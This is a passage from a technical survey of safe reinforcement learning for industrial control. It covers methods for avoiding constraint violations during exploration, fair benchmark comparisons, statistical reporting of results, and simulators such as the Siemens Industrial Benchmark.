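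The constrained methods in the standard suites usually start without knowing which actions are costly. As long as every recorded cost is 0, a Lagrangian agent does not raise its penalty, and CPO has no data showing that any action is costly. A robot in Safety Gym can be one step away from a hazard and still have a cost of 0. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that a penalty in the reward has the same weakness, because the agent has to violate the constraint often enough for the penalty to change its estimates. Tomilin and colleagues give this as the reason every method violated the constraints on their Push and Circle tasks. Ray and colleagues concede for the same reason that a cost limit alone does not make exploration safe.

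Methods that aim for few or no violations therefore need information before learning starts. They differ in what information they need and what they can guarantee.

### Correcting each action

Dalal and colleagues add a safety layer between the policy and the machine. The layer predicts how the proposed action will affect a measured quantity, such as a temperature. If the prediction exceeds a limit $C$, the layer changes the action as little as possible to bring it back. The prediction is

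$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^{\top} a,$$

where $\bar{c}(s)$ is the present reading, $\bar{c}(s')$ the next one, and $a$ the action. A small neural network supplies $g(s)$, which states how strongly each part of the action changes the reading. If the policy proposes the action $\mu(s)$, the layer replaces it with

$$a^{*} = \mu(s) - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^{\top}\mu(s) + \bar{c}(s) - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right).$$

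Suppose a machine is at 95 degrees and must stay below 100, and the designer sets $C$ to 98 to leave a margin. Each extra unit of fuel adds 10 degrees, and the policy proposes adding 0.8 units, which gives a predicted temperature of 103. The layer therefore computes $\lambda = (8 + 95 - 98)/10^2 = 0.05$ and cuts the fuel increase to $0.8 - 0.05 \times 10 = 0.3$ units, which lowers the predicted temperature to 98.

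The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. The method of Dalal and colleagues also requires a system in which an action can prevent a violation within one or a few steps. In BurnSim, a layer that checks only the next step would let the turbine enter states from which no action can prevent a violation.

The researchers first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They then tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball that has to follow a target inside a box and two with a spaceship that has to reach a target without touching the walls. On the ball tasks, the layer treated the outer tenth on each side of the box as forbidden. With the layer, the agent violated no constraints on any task in any of the 10 seeds. The same learning algorithm with a penalty near the walls instead of the layer violated constraints in a substantial share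 of episodes at all six penalty-zone widths tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target.

This is strong evidence for the layer on simple systems, but the published count doesn't directly cover the training episodes, because the researchers counted violations in an evaluation episode after each one. The count also leaves out the 1,000 random episodes, some of which could end in a violation. The researchers prove that the layer makes the smallest correction that meets the limit according to the linear model, but not that it prevents violations. The linear model can be too simple, as it was for the four-legged robot in GUARD.

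Dalal and colleagues suggest that a plant could train the network on its existing records, but their own experiments are a reason for caution. When they held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the network predicted the recorded readings more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well. The layer relies on the network to predict how the readings respond when the action changes. Years of records from a plant in steady operation may contain few such changes, so a network trained on them could predict the records accurately and the safety layer could still work poorly.

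### Exploring outward from known safe states

The Mars rover algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues assumes that nearby states are about equally safe. The designer provides a few states known to be safe, the exact result of every action, and a constant $L$ that limits how fast the safety reading can change with distance. The algorithm then models the reading with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate for every state and a range of uncertainty that widens with distance from past measurements.

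A new state $s$ counts as safe if some known safe state $s'$ satisfies

$$l(s') - L\, d(s, s') \ge h,$$

where $l(s')$ is the lower end of the range at $s'$, $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states, and $h$ is the lowest safe reading. Suppose the reading must stay at or above 10 and can change by at most 2 per metre. If the rover is confident that the reading at its present position is at least 16, every position within 3 metres is safe. The rover also needs a safe route there and back. Among the states whose measurement might enlarge the safe area, it chooses the one with the most uncertain reading.

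Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. It requires a correct $L$ and fails if the ground has a sudden drop that the smoothness assumption excludes.

Thorough exploration can also reduce the reward collected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) tested the algorithm on a 40-by-30-cell map of Mars, where the rover also earned rewards. The algorithm collected 34% of the reward of an agent that knew all the rewards and dangers from the start. It isn't designed to maximise reward, so it spends time on safe areas with little reward.

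The algorithm assumes that the rover's movements can be predicted exactly but that the dangerous places are unknown. The reverse is true of many plants, where engineers often know the highest safe temperature but are unsure how the plant will respond to an action.

### Starting from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, address this second kind of uncertainty. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. The agent tries its own actions and returns to the cautious policy before the cost limit is at risk. At each step it adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate $Q$ of the cost still to come if it takes the next action and then follows the cautious policy. It may take the action only if

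$$c_{<t} + \gamma^{t} Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and there is no discounting. If the cost so far is 12 and the estimate is 9, the sum is 21 and the agent may go ahead. If the cost so far is 16 and the estimate is 10, the sum is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the system is uncertain, so the agent gets more freedom as it collects data.

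The agent does most of its learning inside that model. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still have collected. The agent therefore learns to avoid a takeover wherever its own actions would bring more reward. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, because data from those states can enlarge the set of policies it can recognise as safe.

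Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, and that the agent's performance approaches the best possible under the limit. The proof requires a starting policy that is safe on the real system, known bounds on how abruptly the system can change, and a model whose uncertainty range contains the system's true behavior. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so a policy that behaved like run B in every period of training, with a cost of 150 in 10% of its episodes, would satisfy it.

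Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using a starting policy from a simulator with deliberately wrong physics. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and no other method that stayed within the limit clearly outperformed it. They usually estimated costs by averaging batches of 128 runs, so the highest recorded cost can be a batch average that some single runs exceeded.

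They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres and chose an action 60 times a second. Over five seeds, the car ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy and met the cost constraint throughout training. This is the most direct evidence among these methods that safe learning can work outside a simulator, although a model car is very different from a chemical plant. The software also departs from the theory by estimating uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. The researchers found this reliable in practice, but the estimated range may not always contain the true value.

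*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the pessimistic estimate with a set of randomly drawn models of the system, and accepts a policy only if it is safe in every one of them. The method must start with a rough model, a bound $B$ on how wrong that model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every system within the bound. To be sure with probability $1-\delta$ that one of the drawn models is close to the truth, the agent needs

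$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-n\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}\right)}$$

models, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\phi$ grows with the required closeness. With $n = 4$, $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 490,000 models. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice, so an agent can behave safely in tests without meeting the conditions of its own guarantee.

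### Is it fair to compare methods that start with different knowledge?

If one agent starts with a safe policy and another without one, the difference in their violations mostly measures the value of that policy. Wendl and colleagues avoid this by starting all the methods from the same safe policy. Two of the competing methods are standard constrained methods that can change the starting policy but never return to it when the agent nears danger. The comparison can therefore test whether keeping the safe policy as a fallback is better than using it only as a starting point.

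Dalal and colleagues' comparison is less even, because their safety layer learned from 1,000 random episodes that the agents with penalties did not get. Suppose 300 of those episodes ended in a violation and the main training then had none, while an agent without the earlier data violated the constraint 250 times. A table covering only the main training would show 0 violations against 250, but the full count would be 300 against 250. If the data already exist in a plant's records, using them causes no further damage, and the count of 0 is the relevant one. A fair table should therefore state where the earlier data came from and include any violations needed to collect them.

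Tuning is a less visible kind of prior knowledge. Gronauer found that no single group of settings kept costs within the limit on all tasks, so he searched for good settings on each task and reported the best result. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms at their best in a simulator, but on a plant each trial setting would require another training run with its own violations. Settings can also change how methods rank. On the Push task in CRAX, lowering one general PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of P3O and the two Lagrangian methods to about 81, up from between 25 and 34, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

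A test of which learning method is better should give every method the same starting knowledge. By that standard, the model-based controller in *safe-control-gym* has an unfair head start. But an engineer who already has a working controller and a rough model will want to know which method makes the best use of both, and the head start is useful information for that purpose.

For that engineer, the most informative test would also vary the quality of the starting knowledge. The strongest guarantees depend on the starting policy, or the states assumed to be safe, actually being safe, and an operator may be able to check this only in a simulator. A benchmark could give every method a starting policy that is slightly unsafe on the test system and record how long each method takes to detect the problem.

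## How should results be reported and plotted?

The random seed determines the neural network's starting values, the agent's exploratory actions and often the layout of the task, so the same algorithm can learn a good policy in one training run and nothing useful in the next. A reader who sees only one run can't tell whether a good score came from the algorithm or the seed.

### What a few seeds can show

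Suppose an algorithm reaches a return of about 31 in four runs out of five and fails completely in the fifth, with a return of 0. Its true average is 24.8. A researcher who trains it with three seeds has a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of seeing no failure, and might then report returns of 30, 31 and 32. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the runs, $s$ their standard deviation and $n$ the number of seeds. The factor $t$ allows for small samples and is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. For the three returns, the interval is 31 ± 2.5, which does not include the true average.

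If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with new seeds, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true average. With few runs, this holds only if the results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Runs that either succeed or fail don't produce such a distribution, and three runs are too few to reveal this.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty of average scores in CRAX. They trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of every task and expressed the half-width of the interval around the average score as a percentage of that score. It fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and more slowly after that. With the ten seeds they used for their main results, it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but still about 30% on Push and two of the walking tasks. On Push and the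 robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

Safety Gym's comparison used only three seeds per task, but each headline score averages over 54 runs, so the large gap in violations between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is unlikely to be due to luck. The small gap between the two Lagrangian methods is much less certain, as are results for any single task.

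A narrow interval for the average is also a poor guide to the next run, which matters because a plant operator installs only one policy. Suppose a method's final cost averages 20 with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 seeds, the interval runs from 18 to 22, well below a limit of 25. But if the costs follow a bell curve, about three in ten trained policies exceed the limit.

### Summaries for a handful of runs

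Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how often results from a small number of training runs are misleading. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Some published median scores were far too high or too low. Estimating the median precisely would have taken 50 to 100 runs, and few research groups have the computing resources for that.

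"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" therefore proposes summaries that need fewer runs. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Suppose a method trains on two tasks with four seeds each, giving eight runs. Sorted by size, the normalised returns are 0.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.1, and the costs are 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14, 16 and 900.

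| Summary | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 123.5 |
| Median | 0.65 | 13 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.65 | 13 |
| Worst run | 0.0 | 900 |

For the returns, the IQM is the better summary, because a single run at 4.1 lifts the mean above what seven of the eight runs achieved. The median is also robust to such outliers, but it depends only on the middle one or two values. A method could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median across tasks, while its IQM would drop sharply. For the costs, the run at 900 may be the most important result of the experiment, and both the median and the IQM leave it out.

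Agarwal and colleagues recommend showing uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. For two tasks with four runs each, a program draws four runs at random from each task's four, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean (IQM) of the resulting eight scores. It does this thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Drawing separately for each task keeps every task's weight the same. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. The method has a further weakness for safety results because it can only redraw runs that took place. If none of them contained an accident, the interval for the accident rate runs from zero to zero.

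A performance profile shows all the runs in one curve. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, it plots the share of scores $x_{m,n}$ above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

In the example, 75% of the returns are above 0.55, 50% are above 0.65 and 12.5% are above 1. A method whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every threshold, but the curves often cross. A profile of the costs would drop to 12.5% at 16 and stay there until 900, so a reader would see the disastrous run that the IQM omits.

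Agarwal and colleagues also warn against dividing scores by PPO's scores before averaging. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, doing so produced a few very large values that dominated the average. Safety Gym's normalised scores can be distorted in the same way. Dividing by the range between a task's lowest and highest possible scores avoids this problem if those limits are known.

### Reporting rare disasters

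In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report the typical and worst results side by side. In one test, a simulated drone has to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, although the ceiling is at 3 metres. Their method adds a layer that adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still bring the drone back to a safe state. They trained every method with 10 seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 episodes per method. SAC (soft actor-critic) in the table is a standard learning algorithm.

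| Method | Safe episodes, all seeds together | Safe episodes per seed, IQM | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 47.3% | 45.5% | 0.62 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

The IQM makes CPO look considerably safer than it was, because it leaves out the worst seeds. It also gives SAC with a high penalty a perfect score, although that method exceeded the ceiling in roughly 10 of its 10,000 episodes. The last column shows that it exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 millimetres, which an operator might well accept.

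The first three methods in the table also rank in opposite orders by frequency and severity of violations. CPO was safe most often but had the largest violation, while SAC with a low penalty was safe least often but had the smallest. In a lane-keeping test with a simulated vehicle, CPO's largest violation was 77 metres, in a lane that extends 1.8 metres to either side.

The 10,000 episodes for each method come from only ten policies, so they give a better estimate of how those policies behave than of what another training run would produce. For CPO, the 95% interval for the per-seed figure runs from 33% to 100%. Adding seeds would narrow this interval much more than adding test episodes.

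Yun and colleagues also switched off parts of their method. Without the protective layer, the share of safe drone episodes fell to 0%, so the perfect score measures the policy and the layer together. This matters to anyone who plans to install such a policy, because the layer may fail or rely on a faulty sensor. The proof of safety also assumes that the layer knows the drone's equations of motion, which it does in the simulator. The perfect score therefore supports the correctness of the mathematics and the code, but it is weak evidence that a real drone would be safe.

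### Tuning and the choice of policy

Tuning can change a ranking as much as the choice of method does. In CRAX's tuning trials, lowering PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 put PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O ahead of FOCOPS on the easiest Push task, with returns of about 81, against 50 for FOCOPS. The clip range limits how much one update can change the probability of an action, and FOCOPS does not use it. The original value came from software tuned for robot walking tasks without constraints, and it lowered the returns of only the other three methods.

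These trials used only three seeds, and Push is one of the tasks where results from three seeds looked more certain than results from twenty. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because three methods improved together and an intermediate value of 0.2 gave returns of 67 to 75. The costs hardly changed, but they were so close to the limit of 25 that the rule for counting wins would still matter. With the new setting, the cost was 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian, 25.1 for PID Lagrangian and 25.9 for P3O, so only PPO-Lagrangian was under the limit and could have won.

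FOCOPS also improved with tuning. Changing one of its own settings raised its return on Push to 71, but it was still behind. On the robot-arm task, its best setting reached 131, while the best of the three other methods reached 117 after shorter training. A comparison is fair only if every method is tuned with similar effort, so researchers should report which settings they tried for each method, on which tasks, and with how many seeds and steps.

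Readers should also be careful when combining results from different experiments. With the same listed settings and training length, P3O's return on the robot-arm task was 31 in the three-seed trials and 99 in CRAX's ten-seed comparison. The other methods with both figures also scored lower in the trials, so something besides the seeds may have differed.

A training run produces a long series of policies, and researchers have to choose which one to test. The simplest rule is to take the last. Some researchers instead report the best score reached at any point, which favours lucky measurements. Agarwal and colleagues found that this difference explained why one Atari algorithm, CURL, seemed better than an older one, DER. When they scored DER by CURL's rule, DER did far better than CURL.

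Choosing the policy that looks safest carries the same risk. Suppose a run saves 100 policies, each with a violation in 30% of episodes, and the researcher tests each on 10 episodes. Each policy has a 2.8% chance ($0.7^{10}$) of having no violations in its test. If the tests are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 100 policies will have none. Reporting that policy's test result would give a violation rate of 0% when the true rate is 30%. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the policy first and then testing it on new episodes.

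### Learning curves and cumulative curves

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many comparisons report only the return and cost of the final policy. A learning curve also shows results during training, by plotting average return or cost per episode against training steps, with the cost limit as a dashed line. Ray and colleagues note that early papers compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

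The cost curve usually shows an average over seeds, which can stay below the dashed line marking the cost limit while one run is far above it. If nine runs have a cost of 5 and the tenth has a cost of 150, the average is 19.5. Plotting a thin line for each seed would show the bad run. The shaded band around the average also needs a label, because a confidence interval shrinks as researchers add seeds, while a standard deviation does not.

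Smoothing can hide the spikes. Suppose every episode has a cost of 10 except for one with a cost of 500. A moving average over 50 episodes never rises above 19.8, so the curve stays below the dashed line even though one episode had a cost twenty times the limit. Infrequent logging can have a similar effect. Tomilin and colleagues logged results once per million steps, the length of 1,000 typical episodes. Plotting the highest single-episode cost in each interval alongside the smoothed curve would keep the spikes visible.

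A cumulative curve adds up all violations since the start of training. It never falls, so even a brief violation stays in the total. The curve is steep during dangerous periods and flat during safe ones. The caption should state whether the curve counts every unsafe step or only the cost above the limit.

Dividing the total by the number of steps so far removes much of this advantage. If an agent takes 100 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 and none afterwards, its rate falls from 0.01 after those 10,000 steps to 0.0001 after a million, even though the early damage remains. Ray and colleagues, who recommend the cost rate, concede that a much longer run can average away early harm.

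### Return against cost

In a scatter plot of return against cost, each point is a method. The Pareto front connects the methods that no other method beats on both measures. Such a plot shows the trade-off well, but a method on the front can still be unsafe, because the method with the highest return is always on it, whatever its cost. The plot therefore needs a line at the cost limit.

A plot should also show the uncertainty, for example with one dot for each seed. PPO-Lagrangian beat FOCOPS on CRAX's easiest Goal task only because a difference of 0.2 in cost put FOCOPS over the limit. The uncertainty interval is roughly 5% on either side, or more than 1 unit of cost, so the experiment can't show which of them is really below the limit.

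Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, turned the Pareto front into a scoring rule for their suite of industrial planning problems. They first keep only the methods on the front. They then scale return and violation to values between 0 and 1 within each problem, written $\tilde{R}$ and $\tilde{C}$, and calculate

$$S_\alpha = \alpha\,\tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{C}$$

for 101 weights $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A weight of 0 considers only safety, and a weight of 1 considers only return. The best method is the one that scores highest over the largest share of the weights. By this rule TRPO-Lagrangian was the best overall, with a place on the front in seven of the eight cases they tabulate and the top score in three.

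With this rule, nobody has to pick a single weight. However, Ramanujam and colleagues warn that scaling can shrink large violations and so favour methods with high returns. As a result, including a very unsafe method that nobody would use can change which of two other methods ranks higher. Suppose method A has a return of 100 and a violation of 200, B has 50 and 20, and C has 0 and 2,000. If we scale returns and violations so that the lowest of the three values is 0 and the highest is 1, A's violation becomes 0.09, and A beats B at 85 of the 101 weights. If C's violation were 200 instead, A's would become 1, and A would beat B at only 34 weights.

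Other parts of their reporting are easier to recommend. They count separately how often each method keeps its cost within a limit of 25. Their main experiments mostly use problems without randomness, so ordinary optimisation software can calculate the best return possible under the constraints, which is a better basis for comparison than the return of unconstrained PPO. They also flag a method when its results at the end of training and in the final test differ by more than both 100 and 30%. In a maintenance-scheduling problem, for example, P3O and FOCOPS both had such a gap in cost. However, the final test has only 10 episodes, very few for detecting rare violations.

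### Trajectory maps

A trajectory map plots the robot's path from above, with unsafe steps in red. It shows more clearly than an average cost how an agent avoids hazards. Tomilin and colleagues use such maps to compare unconstrained PPO with CRPO. In one episode of the easiest Goal task, PPO cuts straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO goes around most of them and still reaches 31.

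But each map shows a single episode. On the hardest Circle task, the map for PPO is red throughout because the robot circles outside the permitted area, while CRPO's robot stays inside and only briefly touches a hazard. CRPO's average cost on that task was 25.3, just over the limit, so its map could mislead readers into thinking it solved the task safely. A typical episode and the worst one, chosen by a stated rule, would be more informative than one hand-picked by the researcher.

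The length of a red line shows how far the robot moved inside a hazard, not how long it stayed there. A robot that stops inside a hazard for 200 steps leaves a small red dot, while one that crosses in 10 steps leaves a long line. Marks at equal time intervals along the path would show the time spent. For an industrial plant, the same kind of map could show temperature against pressure.

### When the scoring program changes

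Revising a scoring program can reverse a ranking even when the agents' behaviour is unchanged. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its safety cost includes 10 points for every object that has fallen at the end of an episode. The older version of the program compared each object with a wrong starting position. In tests with a robot that never moved, that version counted teapots as fallen in 87% of checks, and one group of stationary objects as fallen in all 1,950 checks. The version introduced in July 2026 made no such errors in 5,720 checks.

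The older scoring program penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so the more successful models received larger penalties. Jiang scored the same recorded episodes of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions of the program.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, older program | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average cost, newer program | 1.1 | 15.3 |

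The change therefore reversed the safety ranking of these two models. Jiang confirmed this with new seeds, but only for one group of five tasks, which is too few to establish how the models would compare on others. The audit also doesn't show that the newer ranking is right. Almost all of the new gap comes from failed episodes, in which SmolVLA touched obstacles more often. In successful episodes, the two models had nearly the same cost.

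The leaderboard's developers described the revision as a bug fix that would not break anything. Of the 30 published entries, 26 match an arithmetic pattern that the older program produces, so most entries probably still contain that program's errors. Jiang recommends publishing the scoring program's version with every result and logging each episode so that others can rescore it. The test with a motionless robot is also easy to copy in a plant simulator, where a researcher could hold the plant in a known safe state and check that the cost stays at zero.

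### A reporting checklist

A report on safe exploration should include:

- the number of seeds, the return and cost of every run, and the method used to calculate intervals
- the share of safe episodes over all seeds together, and the largest single violation in physical units
- violations during training, including those in tuning runs and in collecting earlier data
- the settings tried for each method, with the tasks, seeds and training steps used to choose them
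- the rule for choosing the saved policy, and its results on new episodes
- results with any safety layer or backup controller switched off, if the test is in simulation
- cost curves with the limit, a line for each seed, the smoothing window and the highest unsmoothed cost
- the versions of the simulator and scoring program, with a log of every test episode

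## Which simulators imitate industrial plants, and how closely?

Most of the results so far come from simulated robots, which get fresh sensor readings at every step and start each episode undamaged. A chemical reactor may take minutes or hours to respond to a change, its sensors don't measure everything about its condition, and its parts wear out. Several research groups have written simulators with some of these features. Some simulators use the equations of a particular process, while others model an invented system that is hard to control for the same reasons as a real plant.

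### The Siemens Industrial Benchmark

The Industrial Benchmark simulates an invented plant. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues drew on Siemens's work with gas and wind turbines to design it. In *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (2017), they write that it is meant to "pose the same hardness and complexity" as real industrial problems, but is "not designed to be an approximation of any real system".

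The agent controls three settings called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one step it can change velocity by up to 1, gain by up to 10 and shift by up to about 5.75. It also sees a setpoint, which here means an outside demand that the agent cannot change, like the load on a power station. The setpoint can stay fixed or move during the run. The last two readings, consumption $c$ and fatigue $f$, determine the reward:

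$$r = -c - 3f .$$

The two pull in opposite directions. Higher velocity and gain reduce fatigue but raise the operating cost, which for setpoint $p$, velocity $v$ and gain $g$ is

$$\theta = \exp\left(\frac{2p + 4v + 2.5g}{100}\right).$$

The agent never sees this cost directly. Its consumption reading blends the costs from five to nine steps earlier:

$$\theta^c_t = \frac{\theta_{t-5} + 2\theta_{t-6} + 3\theta_{t-7} + 2\theta_{t-8} + \theta_{t-9}}{9}.$$

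The program then adds a mis-calibration term, which the following example omits, and random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 plus 2% of the signal, so it grows as consumption rises.

If setpoint, velocity and gain are all at 50 and the agent raises the gain to 60, the operating cost rises at once from about 70 to about 90, but the reading doesn't reflect the increase until much later.

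| Steps after the change | Reading without noise | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 70.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 76.7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 83.4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 2.8 |

Nothing appears in the first five readings. Then about 2 units appear, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise, and the full 20 units appear only at the ninth step.

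Fatigue has no such delay. Its main part, which a partly random factor then scales, depends on the present settings:

$$f_b = \max\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v + 100} - 0.01 g^2\right).$$

An agent that keeps raising the gain therefore sees the benefit before it sees the increase in operating cost. After five increases of 10, the gain is at 100, $f_b$ has dropped from 61 to 0, and the true operating cost has risen from 70 to 245. The next consumption reading is the first to reflect that rise, and it goes up by only 2 units.

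The six readings are also not enough to predict the next state. A full description takes 20 values, and the agent never sees 14 of them. Nine are past operating costs, which an agent with a memory could work out from its own earlier settings. Three belong to the mis-calibration, and two track wear. If either wear value reaches 1.2, it starts to grow by 10% per step, up to a maximum of 5, and fatigue jumps to a higher level. The agent can reverse this by changing its settings, which would not repair a worn bearing. At a setpoint of 50, for example, raising the gain above about 87 resets one of the two values.

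The benchmark's shift setting has a misleadingly named "safe zone", which runs from about 47 to 53 at a setpoint of 50. Holding the shift in the middle of the zone adds nothing to consumption. Moving it out and back in a slow wave can lower consumption by up to 25 units, but keeping it outside for too long can raise consumption by up to 31. The zone is a region where the dynamics settle, not a safety limit, and the best policy leaves it regularly. Counting each departure as a violation would therefore rank the best policies as the most dangerous.

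Hein and colleagues expected most industrial users to learn from recorded data, because plants restrict exploration to avoid damage, so they did not design the Industrial Benchmark mainly for exploration. In an early test, described in *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (2017), Hein, Hentschel and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of random actions, which earned an average reward of −291. The first two learning methods they tried earned about −270. One was an extended form of Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, the method that had found the optimal policy in BurnSim.

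Few operators would allow 10,000 random steps on a turbine. The benchmark paper by Hein and colleagues therefore proposes a more realistic test, in which the data come from a safe but mediocre controller that rarely explores. This test is difficult because large parts of the state space never appear in the data.

The Industrial Benchmark does not measure safety separately from reward, set a safety limit or count unsafe steps. A good score is evidence that a method copes with delay, noise and hidden state, but not that it explores safely. A researcher could add a limit, such as a cap on fatigue, but would have no real machine to justify the number chosen.

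### Nine challenges of real systems

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine difficulties that keep learning agents off real systems:

1. The agent has to learn from few trials on the live system.
2. Actions, readings or rewards arrive late.
3. There are many readings to watch and many things to adjust.
4. Some limits must never, or only rarely, be broken.
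5. Part of the state is hidden, or the system changes over time.
6. The reward is unclear or combines several aims.
7. The agent has to respond as fast as the system runs.
8. The only data may be old logs.
9. Operators want to understand what the controller is doing.

They write that many real systems have all nine to some degree. Two of their remarks about limits apply directly to plants. Violations are rare in a plant's logs, so an agent that learns from the logs sees few examples of what to avoid. A plant may also have a watchdog controller that takes over at a limit, but they think the agent should not count on it. The follow-up paper explains that the agent may otherwise learn a policy that leaves safety to the watchdog.

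The follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), presents a test suite covering every challenge except the last. The suite adds adjustable disturbances, such as late readings and failing sensors, to four standard tasks (a pole on a cart and three walking bodies). It does not simulate industrial plants.

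Each task has several constraints. The cart task, for example, limits the cart's position, its acceleration, and the pole's speed when the pole is nearly upright. At every step the program records whether each constraint holds, and it counts violations of each one separately. A single coefficient tightens or loosens all the limits.

The constraints play a small part in the experiments, however. The agents in the main constraint test ignored them, so the results show only how often an uninformed agent breaks each limit. In another test, the researchers put safety into the reward:

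$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c ,$$

where $r_b$ is the ordinary reward and $r_c$ is the number of constraints that hold at that step. As they raised $\alpha$, violations fell quickly, but the agents soon did worse at the task itself. This is a fixed trade-off like the penalties discussed earlier, with no cost limit, and the researchers themselves call it naive.

They also combined the disturbances into one test meant to resemble a complete real system. At the mildest level, actions and readings arrive 3 steps late and rewards 10 steps late. Actions and readings carry a little noise, and sensors have a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step. The agent also receives ten meaningless extra readings, and the simulated body changes slightly between episodes. Each disturbance alone left the agents close to their best scores. The table shows the average return of one standard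 algorithm, D4PG, trained with all of them at once.

| Task | No disturbances | Mild | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 |
| Walker | 983 | 514 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 |

With a second algorithm, the humanoid's return fell from 788 to about 1 at the mild level. So a good score in a simulator without faults is weak evidence of how well an algorithm will perform on a system with several small faults at once. But neither algorithm was designed for such faults, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention methods that give the agent its recent history or a memory, which might recover some of the lost return.

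The effect of a delay also depends on what is delayed. Late actions and late readings quickly reduced the return, while late rewards did little harm in most tasks until the delay reached about 100 steps, with the humanoid as the exception. In the Industrial Benchmark, the delay affects the consumption reading and hence the reward, but the agent sees its own settings immediately.

Learning from logged data was even harder. The researchers recorded data from partly trained agents and used it to train two algorithms that could not gather more. On clean data, the better algorithm performed decently on the walker and four-legged robot tasks, but not on the other two. On data with the mild disturbances, it learned something useful only on the four-legged robot task.

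The combined test leaves out the safety constraints, so it doesn't measure how delay and sensor faults affect safety. In BurnSim, the humming grows by 80% per step at a fuel level of 0.90, so a reading that arrived three steps late would show less than a fifth of the actual humming. Any safety layer that relied on that reading would react too late.

The experiments do not meet the first challenge either. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, which would take 82 years on a plant that completes one production run a day.

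### Simulated process plants

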